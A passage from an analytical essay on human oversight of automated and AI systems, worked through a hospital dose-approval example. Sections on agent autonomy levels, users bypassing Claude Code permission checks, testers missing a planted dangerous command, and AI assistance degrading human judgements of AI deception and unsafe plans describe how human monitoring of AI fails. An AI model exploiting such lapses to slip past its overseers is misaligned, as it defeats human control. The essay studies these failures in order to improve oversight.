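Sidney Dekker and David Woods attacked the whole approach in a 2002 paper, asking whether Fitts-style lists were "abracadabra". They argued that designers can't replace a person with a machine at one task and leave the rest of the job unchanged, because automation creates new work and new ways to fail. They wanted designers to ask how people and machines could get along together. Parasuraman and colleagues had already accepted part of this, writing in 2000 that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The two groups disagree mainly about whether a scale of levels can capture that change.

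The debate over levels of automation was sharpest in a special issue of the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*, which opened with a paper by the engineer David Kaber. He acknowledged that predictions based on levels of automation had been inconsistent, but wanted to repair the approach. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, Kaber (2019) wrote that designers need descriptive accounts of how people respond to different levels, which researchers could use to build more detailed frameworks. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) defended the trade-off model and argued that simplifying it in some ways and elaborating it in others would answer some of Kaber's concerns.

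In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning thought the approach probably could not be fixed. Most of the participants in the 2014 meta-analysis were students doing laboratory tasks, and only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. Jamieson and Skraaning combined those four with their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear operators worked in a full-scale simulator. For routine performance, one of the five studies showed a clear benefit from more automation, one showed clear harm and three showed no clear effect. The nuclear operators' situation awareness improved with more automation, the opposite of what the trade-off model predicts.

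This is a serious objection to using the averages for a hospital ward. It is a weaker objection to the other half of the trade-off, because only one of the five studies, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown. That study found no effect, but one null result can't establish whether experts avoid the problem. Safety analysts most need evidence about skilled people at the moment when the automation fails, and that evidence is missing. Earlier findings on driving are also mixed, according to Vasta and Biondi (2025) in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, with some studies reporting poor levels of workload under partial automation and others reporting about the same workload as in manual driving.

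Practitioners have had mixed experiences as well. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had adopted strict definitions of levels and then dropped them. Pilots choose the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions separately and in many combinations, which did not fit a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone present found the levels useful, and nobody did. Carmakers and regulators, however, have made considerable use of the six levels of driving automation from the engineering body SAE International.

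Kaber's remaining argument was that levels of automation are the best thing human factors can offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the lack of a replacement doesn't make a bad model good, which seems right. They prefer to build prototypes and test them with experts in realistic settings. This produces knowledge a designer can trust, but it is slow and only covers systems that somebody has already built.

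### One system instead of two

Erik Hollnagel and Woods had developed the joint cognitive system as a different starting point. The analyst treats the person and the machine as a single unit, rather than dividing tasks between them, and asks how well that unit keeps a situation under control. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* draws on Lee's similar contrast between asking "who does what" and asking "how to work together". For the hospital, the unit would be the nurse, the AI, the screen and perhaps the pharmacist she can call, and the analyst would count the harmful doses that get past all of them.

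In *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to AI. In their framework, the person and the AI each perceive, comprehend and predict, following Endsley's three levels, and share the results through a common interface. The framework treats them as equal cognitive partners but gives the person the final say, and it is not obvious how both can hold when the person and the AI disagree. One application is a car display that shows the driver what the system has perceived and what it predicts will happen. The group reports that better understanding between driver and system helped drivers adjust their trust as conditions changed.

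Treating the pair as one unit avoids the error of adding up separate test scores. But the framework is a diagram of boxes and arrows and gives no rules for calculating how often the unit will fail. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this in their list of open problems, which includes when to transfer control, how to model trust over many rounds of interaction, and a lack of computational tools and test platforms.

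### Levels for AI agents

The idea of levels has returned in work on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a command line. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes three current ways to define an agent's level of autonomy: by its performance on tasks, by its role towards the user, and by the user's role towards it. The terms conflict between scales. For example, "consultant" refers to the AI at level 2 of one scale, where it works only when someone calls on it, but to the user at level 3 of another, where the agent leads.

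The second of those scales comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. On this definition, autonomy is a choice that developers make and not a by-product of capability, since they can require a very capable agent to ask before every step. The right-hand column here applies their levels to the hospital:

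| User's role | Division of work | Dose example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | User plans and directs, agent helps on request | Nurse works out the dose and asks the AI to check it |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over | Nurse and AI split the patient list |
| 3. Consultant | Agent leads and asks for advice | AI sets doses after asking the nurse about each patient |
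| 4. Approver | Agent asks only for sign-off or when stuck | AI sets doses and the nurse approves them |
| 5. Observer | User can only watch or shut the agent down | AI doses patients and the nurse reads the log |

On Feng and colleagues' five-level scale, the nurse is an approver, at level 4. The same arrangement was in the middle of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Level 4 differs from level 1 in who did the planning. An approve button doesn't distinguish them, because an agent at level 1 may also make suggestions that wait for the user's approval. Feng and colleagues recommend level 4 for large numbers of low-stakes decisions and level 1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, so by their advice the hospital has given its nurse the wrong role. They also leave open how to stop approvers from rubber-stamping.

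Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate in a given setting. To find an agent's level, testers would first let it work alone, then add user involvement step by step until it passed an accuracy threshold. This test fits their definition badly because it measures how much help an agent needs, which depends largely on its capability, and would not show whether the user notices the agent's mistakes. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) nonetheless uses the levels to sort a company's own agents by risk, with stricter controls at higher levels.

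### What approvers actually do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. At the time of the study, users had to approve each action by default. Newer users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

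Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the data don't show that the watching is effective. Interruptions would probably rise anyway, because users who no longer approve actions have few other ways to intervene. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), but 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Claude itself classified the reasons, and the figures cover one company's product, which people use almost entirely for software.

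A second set of figures, from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), is more worrying. Users approve 97% of requests for permission, but they reject 39% of the whole plans the agent presents. Sixty-two percent of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks switched off.

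The 97% approval rate proves little by itself, because an analyst can't use an approval rate to distinguish good supervision from none without knowing how many of the requests were bad. If 20 of 1,000 doses are harmful, a perfect nurse approves 98% of the doses and a nurse who never looks approves 100%.

In an experiment by Anthropic, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This difference is consistent with learned carelessness, but it may also arise because people who click fast reach their fiftieth request sooner.

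If the nurse did no better than these testers, about 17 of the day's 20 harmful doses would reach patients instead of two. She probably would do better, because she has clinical training and a real patient, while the testers had nothing at stake, not even their own code. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing permission requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. Even so, the experiment measured the right thing, and a hospital could do the same by slipping a few harmful proposals into the nurse's queue, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching patients.

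### When help makes people copy mistakes

People also supervise AI by judging its output, for instance deciding whether an agent's plan is safe or whether a model has lied. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 such judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. Some people worked unaided. Others saw three candidate answers from an AI, each with a short rationale, or worked through subtasks that an AI had set up and partly filled in. Three people judged each item, and the researchers used the most common answer.

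People's overall accuracy was about the same without help (62.5%), with candidate answers (61.7%) and with subtasks (64.5%). But on items where the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks. On items where the AI was right, it rose by 7.3 and 11.5 percentage points. Help brought people's judgements closer to the AI's, which made them less useful as a check on it. They gave the right verdict on unsafe agent plans 89.7% of the time without help, but 81.2% and 84.9% of the time with the two kinds of help.

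Shi and colleagues had tried to prevent this by showing the candidate answers in random order and hiding the AI's confidence. People still struggled to find the right answer when the AI's first choice was wrong and another candidate was correct. On one set of items about deception, only 11% of those who chose from the list picked the correct answer. The subtasks often left people little to do independently, because on one dataset the AI had already filled in 96% of them.

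The comparison was not randomized, so some of the change may come from differences between the groups. The raters were also online workers, not specialists. But the result shows a weakness in how people usually evaluate such tools. A hospital that measured only the nurse's overall accuracy could conclude that a new explanation panel was harmless even though she was missing many more of the AI's errors.

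It also seems to contradict the clinical data on complementarity, where doctors lost accuracy mainly by ignoring good advice. This may be because those doctors recorded a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, whereas Shi and colleagues' raters saw the AI's answer before giving their own. People may well stick to an answer once they have committed to it, but may otherwise adopt the AI's. Shi and colleagues suggest testing the effect of asking for the human judgement first. If this explanation is right, doing so would replace some misuse with disuse, which would be better or worse depending on which kind of error does more harm.

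### From tendencies to numbers

These theories mostly predict the direction of an effect rather than its size. They predict that more automation helps in routine operation but hurts recovery from failures, that people check a more reliable AI less, and that a longer run of requests lowers the detection rate. Designers can use these predictions to decide what to test, but the predictions are seldom enough to settle a decision, as a simple calculation shows.

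Let *f* be the fraction of days on which the AI is down. Suppose that a more automated system prevents *g* harmful doses on a normal day, but that its nurses, out of practice, let through *l* extra harmful doses on a day without it. The hospital gains from the change only if

(1 − *f*) × *g* > *f* × *l*.

If *g* is 1 and *l* is 50, the change does more good than harm as long as the AI is down less than one day in 51. If *l* is 500, the limit is one day in 501. The lumberjack effect implies only that *g* and *l* are positive, which the hospital could have guessed, and not how large they are.

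Estimating failure probabilities would require measuring how often people fail under each combination of task, level of automation, reliability, workload and experience. Fitts's group called for these measurements in 1951. Jamieson and Skraaning quote the researcher Harold Price, who wrote in 1985, "Such data do not now exist, and they probably never will." A single experiment can produce a probability, as Anthropic's did, but it applies only to those testers and that task. None of these theories can justify assuming that it also holds in a hospital.

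A guarantee is even further off, because it needs a limit on what people might do, not just a description of what they tend to do. The theory of automation bias does not rule out a day on which the nurse approves all 20 harmful doses. An analyst who assumes the worst can say that no more than 20 will get through, but that bound requires no psychology, and it rises to 1,000 if the nurse might change good doses into harmful ones.

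## Which parts of human performance can be calculated?

Two groups of engineers developed methods for calculating human performance because they needed the figures for their work. Analysts of nuclear plants developed human reliability analysis because they needed the probability of operator error to estimate the risk of an accident. Aircraft designers developed manual control theory to predict, before the first flight, whether a pilot could hold a new aircraft steady. The theory describes a person's steering movements with the kind of equations that engineers use for an autopilot. Researchers have compared the predictions of both methods with what trained operators did.

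### From a task to an error probability

The best-known method of human reliability analysis is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann) described it in a 1980 draft and a final version in 1983. *A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) explained how to use it in the risk assessment of a whole plant.

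The analyst divides a task into steps and looks up a base error probability for each in the handbook. This is the chance of getting that step wrong in ordinary conditions. Many of the handbook's figures come from expert judgement because measurements were scarce. The analyst then adjusts the figures for performance-shaping factors, such as stress, training or a badly arranged control panel. Next, the analyst draws an event tree, a diagram that branches into success and failure at each step. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance of that sequence of events.

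Suppose the nurse's review of a harmful dose has three steps, with invented error probabilities. She may not open the lab result (6%), may not recognize that the dose is too high (3%), or may enter the correction wrongly (1%). Her chance of getting all three steps right, and so stopping the dose, is 0.94 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 90%. This is the same detection rate as before, but now the hospital can see where the errors come from. If the screen displayed the lab result automatically and she always read it, her miss rate would fall from 10% to 4%, and fewer than one harmful dose a day, instead of two, would reach patients.

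Later methods changed how analysts arrive at the probabilities. SPAR-H, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 2005, has only two base values, 0.01 for a diagnosis and 0.001 for an action. The analyst multiplies the base value by a number for each of eight performance-shaping factors. If checking a dose counts as a diagnosis, the nurse misses 1% of harmful doses in ordinary conditions. Barely enough time (×10) and high stress (×2) raise this to 20%. A poorly designed screen (another ×10) would raise it to 200%, which is impossible, so with three or more adverse factors the analyst uses a correction:

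probability = *bF* / (*b*(*F* − 1) + 1),

where *b* is the base value and *F* is the product of the multipliers. With *b* = 0.01 and *F* = 200, the result is 67%. Depending on what the analyst decides about three working conditions, the prediction for the same nurse is 0.2, 4 or 13 harmful doses a day.

Erik Hollnagel's CREAM (1998) starts from the situation rather than the steps of the task. The analyst rates nine working conditions and infers which of four modes of control the person is in: "strategic" (the most control), "tactical", "opportunistic" or "scrambled" (the least). Each mode has a range of failure probabilities, and the ranges are so wide that the nurse's 10% lies within or on the edge of three of the four.

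The NRC's newer method, IDHEAS, separates running out of time from errors of perception, understanding, decision or action. If the nurse has a 10% chance of not finishing her check in time and a 10% chance of getting it wrong when she does finish, she misses 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% of harmful doses, or nearly four a day.

### When one error makes another more likely

All these sums for the nurse assume that she is no more likely to miss an error because the AI made it. Human reliability analysts have a way to relax such assumptions. With THERP, they judge how closely two tasks are related in function, place and time, choose one of five levels of dependence, and use the matching formula to work out how likely the second task is to fail after the first has failed. In the formulas, *p* is the chance of failing the second task if the two are independent. The table uses the nurse's 10%:

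| Dependence | Chance of missing the error | With *p* = 0.1 | Harmful doses per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 10% | 2 |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*)/20 | 14.5% | 2.9 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*)/7 | 22.9% | 4.6 |
| High | (1 + *p*)/2 | 55% | 11 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 20 |

Swain and Guttmann meant these formulas for successive human tasks, so treating the AI's harmful proposal as the first failure extends their method. Applying the formulas to a second nurse who checks the first one's approvals would be closer to the original use. If each nurse independently misses 10% of harmful doses, 0.2 a day get past both. At high dependence, the second nurse misses 55% of what the first one missed, so 1.1 a day get through and the second check helps much less.

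All five formulas have the form *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*, where the weight *a* is 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. The miss rate therefore can't fall below *a*, and at high dependence even a nurse with perfect skill would miss half of the AI's errors. At that level, training that cut her own miss rate from 10% to 5% would reduce the daily figure only from 11 to 10.5. The hospital would do better to reduce the dependence, for instance by asking her to work out a dose before she sees the AI's.

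The results depend heavily on these weights, and nobody knows where the weights came from. According to Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, they had no documented technical basis. The handbook itself recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park rearranged the formula so that researchers can estimate the weight from an experiment:

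*a* = (observed failure rate after an earlier failure − *p*) / (1 − *p*).

Yang and Park tried it on student operators who ran a simulated reactor start-up. In eight example pairs of actions, the weight ranged from 20% to 100%, well above THERP's low level. These estimates are probably too high. Each is based on only one or two students who failed both actions, and the examples include no pairs where nobody failed both. Yang and Park also set *p* at 0.1%, the SPAR-H value for an action, although between 6% and 33% of the students failed the earlier action in each pair. If 20% of people fail a second action after failing the first, the weight is about 20% with their value of *p* but 11% if *p* is 10%.

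The same formula can be applied to people who check an AI. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, people working unaided misjudged 37.5% of items. People who saw the AI's candidate answers misjudged 79.4% of the items that the AI got wrong. This gives a weight of (0.794 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375), or 67%, which is between high and complete dependence. Much of this dependence arose because some items were hard for both people and the AI. People working unaided misjudged 63.3% of the items that the AI got wrong, which gives a weight of 41%. If the groups were comparable, the rest comes from the AI's influence on people.

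A nurse with a weight of 67% would let through about 14 of the 20 harmful doses. This suggests that an analyst should measure the dependence between a person and an AI rather than assume it is low, but the figure isn't a forecast, because the raters were not nurses.

### How well the predictions matched real crews

*The International HRA Empirical Study* (NRC, 2014) is the most thorough test of these methods of human reliability analysis (HRA). Fourteen crews of licensed operators worked through simulated emergencies in a full-scale control room in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts used a variety of methods to predict how likely the crews were to fail at 15 defined actions. The crews didn't know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who assessed their performance didn't see the predictions.

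In one scenario, a tube burst in a steam generator, and the crew had to identify and isolate that generator. All 14 crews managed this in the basic version, but only seven did when the radiation readings that help to reveal the leak also failed. One team of analysts, using THERP and a simplified version of it, had put the probability of failure at 2%. Another team predicted 2.5% for an action at which every crew failed. The crews had to keep interpreting the situation while they followed the emergency procedure, but both teams had assumed that operators would have nothing left to diagnose by then.

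The teams also disagreed. Even after excluding the highest and lowest prediction for each action, the others typically differed by a factor of about 100 in the burst-tube scenarios and about 10 in scenarios where the plant lost its feedwater. No method was consistently too cautious or too optimistic, so a regulator can't choose one and treat its results as a safe overestimate. Taken together, the predictions were better at ranking the actions, mostly matching the observed order of difficulty, though many individual teams got the order wrong.

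Fourteen crews are too few to test a small probability. If none of the 14 fails, the true failure rate could plausibly be anything from 0.01% to 13%. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. The study could therefore expose serious underestimates for the hardest actions but could not check most of the low probabilities that analysts assign to routine ones.

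The feedwater scenarios also provided a rare test of the dependence formulas. In the harder version, seven of the ten crews that the researchers could analyse failed to start emergency cooling before the steam generators boiled dry, but all seven started it later, in time to prevent core damage. If dependence had been high, each crew would have had at least a 50% chance of failing again, and the chance of all seven succeeding would have been below 1%. Most analysts had used THERP's approach to dependence, and their predictions were too pessimistic. The NRC suggests that they gave too much weight to features that stayed the same, such as the crew and the location, and too little to new information that arrives after a mistake. By the same reasoning, an abnormal blood result an hour later might help the nurse to catch an error that she and a colleague had both missed on the approval screen.

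In a follow-up study at a US plant, nine teams used four methods, with at least two teams on each, so the researchers could separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. The analysts could also visit the plant and interview its trainers. Their predictions varied less and fitted the crews' performance better than in the first study, although the study included only four crews. But the NRC found that teams using the same method sometimes reached similar numbers for quite different reasons. *Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* likewise concludes that the level of analysis depends largely on the analyst's knowledge and experience.

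On this evidence, human reliability analysis is useful for finding the weak steps in a task and judging roughly which tasks are most dangerous. But a single estimate from it, such as a 2% chance of failure, could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Extending the method to work with AI

Human reliability analysts have only begun to consider AI. In *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* (2026), Jafarli and Al-Douri analysed the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crash as a step towards analysing people who work with AI. They used a method called Phoenix, which links each possible error to its causes in a network of probabilities. They divided the crew's response into five tasks, from holding the control column to trimming the stabilizer by hand, and calculated an error probability for each. Stress and divided attention, for example, raised the chance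 of operating the column wrongly from 0.029% to 0.08%.

The highest error probability was for trimming by hand, where the crew did fail, and the lowest were for two tasks that the crew carried out. This is weak support for the method because Jafarli and Al-Douri already knew the outcome. They also count the trimming failure as a human error, although by their own account the aircraft was flying so fast that the force on the trim wheel was too great to control by hand. Most importantly, they calculated probabilities only for the crew. They leave two steps to future work: defining how an AI can fail and combining those failures with the human ones. A hospital would need both to calculate how often a wrong proposal and a missed check coincide.

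### The pilot as part of a control loop

Manual control theory is about continuous movement, such as keeping an aircraft's nose at a chosen angle, and its predictions are much more precise. *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior* (McRuer and Krendel, 1974) summarizes the experiments behind it. A person watched a screen showing an error, the gap between where the simulated vehicle was and where it should be. The target moved unpredictably, and the person used a small stick to try to keep the error near zero.

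People changed their behaviour to suit the machine. When the stick set the vehicle's speed, their movements were almost a scaled copy of the error, about 0.14 seconds late. When it set the vehicle's position directly, they responded to the accumulated error. When it set the acceleration, they had to anticipate by responding to how fast the error was changing, and the delay grew to 0.43 seconds.

With all these machines, the person and the machine together behaved in nearly the same way. This regularity is the crossover model:

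rate of change of the vehicle's position at time *t* = *ω* × error at time *t* − *τ*.

The person and machine together act as an integrator (a device that adds up its input over time) with a delay. The delay *τ* includes the person's reaction time and any lag in the machine. The crossover frequency *ω* measures how strongly the pair corrects an error. The model leaves out a small random part of the person's movements, which McRuer and Krendel call the remnant.

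The model is useful because engineers can calculate from it whether the loop is stable. Imagine that the error swings back and forth in a regular wave, and call a full swing 360°. Integration makes the correction lag by 90°, and the delay adds a further lag of *ω* × *τ*, converted from radians to degrees. If the total reaches 180° at the crossover frequency, the correction arrives half a swing late and pushes the vehicle in the direction it is already going. The remaining distance from that point is the phase margin:

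phase margin = 90° − *ωτ*.

With a crossover frequency of 4 radians per second and a delay of 0.3 seconds, *ωτ* is 1.2 radians, or about 69°, and the margin is about 21°. If a new automatic function adds 0.1 seconds of delay and the pilot does not adapt, *ωτ* rises to 1.6 radians, or about 92°. The margin is then negative, and each swing is larger than the one before.

A pilot can recover the margin by correcting more gently, but then follows the target less closely. At a crossover frequency of 3 radians per second, a delay of 0.4 seconds again gives a margin of 21°. When the target moves slowly compared with the crossover frequency, the typical error is inversely proportional to that frequency, so lowering the frequency from 4 to 3 radians per second makes the error about a third larger. That may be too large for a demanding task, such as landing in gusty wind.

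The crossover model describes tracking tasks, so it doesn't apply to the nurse's main job, which is approving doses. It is more relevant if she adjusts an infusion by hand to keep a patient's blood pressure on target. A drug that takes minutes to act also creates a delay, and she will overshoot if she corrects too strongly before she sees the effect. But the figures for pilots would not apply to her, because McRuer and Krendel's subjects reacted within fractions of a second.

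### Predicting pilot-induced oscillation

When the phase margin falls to zero in flight, the result is a pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's own corrections keep the aircraft swinging. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) argues that most of the severe oscillations attributed to pilot error actually result from an interaction with the aircraft that misleads the pilot.

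To predict the problem, engineers calculate or measure how far the aircraft's response lags behind the stick at each frequency. They then assume a pilot who moves the stick in proportion to the error, and find the frequency at which the total lag reaches 180°, which is the fastest correction the loop can sustain. They also check how quickly the lag grows near that point, because a steep increase means a slightly more forceful pilot will suddenly lose control. Finally, they compare the results with limits drawn from test pilots' ratings of earlier aircraft.

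The National Research Council illustrates this with two sets of aircraft characteristics that pilots tested in flight:

| | Good aircraft | Bad aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency at which oscillation begins (radians per second) | 6.17 | 3.54 |
| Phase delay, a measure of how fast the lag grows (seconds) | 0.054 | 0.19 |
| Pilots' handling ratings (1 is best, 10 is worst) | 2, 2, 3 | 8, 10, 8 |

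Pilots experienced several oscillations in the bad aircraft. The calculation and the ratings agree well, though engineers chose this pair as an illustration and had used similar flight data to set their limits.

The method works best while the aircraft responds in proportion to the stick. Many severe oscillations involve rate limiting, which occurs when the pilot commands a control surface to move faster than its motor can drive it. The National Research Council describes an aircraft that handles very well, with a total delay of 0.3 seconds and a margin of about 25°. If the pilot's stick movements become 10% to 20% larger, the surface can fall behind. This has the same effect as suddenly adding another 0.12 seconds of delay, which removes the whole margin, even if the pilot has flown the aircraft for years without any sign of the problem.

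In 1997 there were no general criteria for oscillations that involve rate limiting or other abrupt changes. For simpler oscillations, the National Research Council reviewed five prominent criteria and found that none was sufficient by itself. A report from NATO's aerospace research group, AGARD (1995), had noted that oscillations still often occurred in new aircraft despite all the research. An engineer who knows the aircraft's lags can predict many of these oscillations, but will miss those that arise outside the conditions in the model.

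### Why conversation is harder to calculate

Both approaches benefited from narrow tasks. A crew must isolate a steam generator or a pilot must cancel a visible error, so researchers can define failure before the session begins. The operators were also trained. McRuer and Krendel report that a person's crossover frequency rises with practice and then levels off, and this stability makes prediction possible. Researchers could also repeat the measurements with the task and the machine unchanged. McRuer and Krendel stress that each description holds only for a specific situation and must be replaced when conditions change.

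By contrast, a patient at home who asks a chatbot what to do about a missed dose follows no procedure, so an analyst has no list of steps from which to draw an event tree. Her goal may also change as she goes on to ask about side effects and then about stopping the drug. A phase margin has no obvious meaning here, because there is no fixed target from which to measure an error and she can pause for an hour without making anything unstable.

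One user may be a patient with no training, and the next may be a pharmacist. An analyst could calculate an average error probability for the two, but it would describe neither. Performance-shaping factors are supposed to account for such differences, but their multipliers come from work with professional operators. There is no reason to expect them to fit a frightened patient who doesn't know which facts matter.

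Chatbot developers can record far more conversations than any simulator could produce, but they usually don't know the outcomes. The staff at Halden could see whether a crew had isolated the right generator, but developers can rarely tell from a chat log whether the patient took the advice or came to harm. They may also replace the model before anyone has collected enough outcomes to estimate a rate.

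Approving doses in a hospital is closer to the control room than to the chatbot. The task is narrow, the nurse is trained, and the hospital can keep measuring her miss rate by planting errors. If she missed 10 of 100, her true miss rate would probably be between 5% and 18%, so she would approve between one and four harmful doses a day. The hospital would need to repeat the test whenever the AI changed, because a new version may make errors that are harder to spot.

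## What does human–computer interaction research contribute?

Early researchers in human–computer interaction calculated how long a person needs to do a task on a computer, whereas human reliability analysts calculate how often people fail. Human–computer interaction research has since added exact ways to describe what a user can see and undo, a rule for when software should act without being asked, and widely used design guidelines. Most of this work aimed to make software quick and easy to use, so its value for safety analysis varies.

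### Predicting how long a task takes

Card (1978), in *Studies in the Psychology of Computer Text Editing Systems*, described how people use a computer in terms of goals, operators, methods and selection rules, an approach now called GOMS. An operator is an elementary action such as pressing a key, and a method is a sequence of operators that achieves a goal. If the user knows several methods, a selection rule determines which one she uses. For example, a nurse correcting a dose might pick the new one from a menu, and type it only if the menu doesn't include it.

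The simplest version is the keystroke-level model, which Card, Moran and Newell (1980), in *The Keystroke-Level Model for User Performance Time with Interactive Systems*, proposed for predicting how long an expert takes over a given task. The analyst lists the actions, looks up a standard time for each and adds them up, so nobody has to build the software first. Kieras (1993), in *Using the Keystroke-Level Model to Estimate Execution Times*, recommends 1.1 seconds for pointing with a mouse, 0.2 for a click and 1.2 for a routine mental act, such as finding something on the screen. Here are three ways in which the nurse might approve a dose, with times in seconds:

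| Step | Approves without the lab result | Opens the lab result | Lab result already on screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the dose | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Point to the lab tab and click | – | 1.3 | – |
| Find the value and compare it with the dose | – | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Point to "approve" and click | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| **Total** | **2.5** | **6.2** | **4.9** |

Opening every lab result adds about an hour to the nurse's day across 1,000 doses. Displaying the results automatically would save about 22 minutes of that.

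Such calculations can correct a designer's intuition. Kieras considers adding a "delete" command to a Macintosh menu so that users needn't drag files to the trash can. The command is slower than dragging, at 4.8 seconds against 3.5, unless a window is covering the trash can.

The model applies to experts who do routine tasks without error. The 1.2 seconds doesn't cover hard thinking, so a difficult clinical judgement would take longer than the time in the table. The times are more useful as a minimum. Even with Kieras's fastest figures, reading a lab result that is already on the screen and approving the dose takes 2.8 seconds. If the hospital's log shows approvals after two seconds, the nurse probably isn't reading the results.

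The model's main weakness for safety is that it counts a skipped check as time saved. Kieras estimates that a new user needs about 12 seconds to delete a file and an experienced user about six, partly because the experienced user no longer verifies each step. He notes that experienced users sometimes make errors as a result, but the total doesn't include those errors.

### Behaviour as the best available choice

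An analyst using the keystroke-level model has to know what the user will do. Computational rationality is a way to derive the user's behaviour. *Computational Rationality as a Theory of Interaction* (Oulasvirta, Jokinen and Howes, 2022) assumes that users do what is best for them, given the limits of their minds and their experience of the task.

Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), in the textbook chapter *Rationality*, explain the method using the example of a person looking for a command in a menu. The analyst describes the search as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and rewards. The state is the command the person is looking at, and the action is where to look next. Finding the right command might earn 100 points, and each look at a wrong one might lose a point. A learning program then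 tries behaviours in simulation, typically millions of them, until it finds a strategy whose average score is close to the highest possible.

The program learns its strategies without the analyst programming them. When the menu is in random order, it learns to scan systematically. When related commands are grouped together, it learns to look at the first item of each group and skip the groups that seem wrong. In the version that Howes et al. (2018) describe, the problem also includes the person's limits of memory, perception and movement, so a change in those limits can change the strategy.

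A much simpler calculation applies the same idea to the nurse. Opening a lab result costs her 3.7 seconds. Suppose that it lets her catch 90% of the harmful doses she would otherwise approve, and that she values each catch as much as *V* seconds of her time. Opening the result is worthwhile if

(share of doses she believes are harmful) × 0.9 × *V* > 3.7.

If she believes the true figure of 2%, *V* must exceed only about three and a half minutes, and any conscientious nurse would check. But after a long run of good proposals, she might believe that only one dose in 10,000 is harmful. *V* must then exceed 11 hours, and on a busy ward she may reasonably skip the check. The formula therefore accounts for learned carelessness without assuming that she is lazy. It also helps to compare remedies. Putting the lab result on the screen lowers the threshold from 11 hours to about seven, whereas planting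 enough harmful proposals to restore her belief to 2% lowers it to a few minutes.

The conclusion depends on *V*, which nobody has measured. Hornbæk and colleagues limit quantitative predictions to settings where the user's environment and rewards are well known, and call modelling inner motivations an open challenge. An analyst who can choose the rewards after seeing the behaviour can explain almost anything a user does, so the real test is to fix the rewards in advance and predict how often nurses will check on a new screen.

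The approach is still promising for safety because it can represent the closed loop. In *Towards machines that understand people*, Howes, Jokinen and Oulasvirta (2023) argue that a cooperative AI has to predict how people will adapt to its actions, not just estimate their present state.

### What the user can see and undo

In 1986 the psychologist Donald Norman described two gaps between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution is the gap between what the user wants to do and the actions the machine offers. It is wide for a nurse who wants to halve a dose but finds only "approve" and "reject" buttons. The gulf of evaluation is the gap between what the machine has done and what the user can tell it has done. If the nurse changes a dose and the screen shows only "order updated", she can't tell whether the machine recorded the right dose.

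AI has probably narrowed the gulf of execution, since people can now state a goal in their own words, and widened the gulf of evaluation, since they may have to judge a long series of actions they didn't choose. Norman's terms help designers find such problems, but he gave no way to measure a gulf or prove a design has closed it.

The computer scientists Alan Dix and Colin Runciman made some of these ideas exact in 1985. In their PIE model, *P* is the set of possible input sequences, *E* is the set of effects, and *I* is the function that gives the effect of each sequence. An undo command works if, for every sequence *p* and every further command *c*,

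*I*(*p*, *c*, undo) = *I*(*p*).

This means that doing something and undoing it leaves the system as it was. If the effect includes everything that can influence later behaviour, and undo must also reverse itself, the equation can hold only if every command does the same thing. Suppose that command *a* takes the system from state *s* to state *x*. Undo takes it back to *s*, and a second undo must reverse the first and return it to *x*, so undo takes *s* to *x*. If another command *b* takes *s* to *y*, the same argument shows that undo takes *s* to *y*. But undo can take *s* to only one state, so *x* and *y* must be the same. No useful system can have an undo like this, so designers have to treat undo as a special case, for instance by adding a separate redo command.

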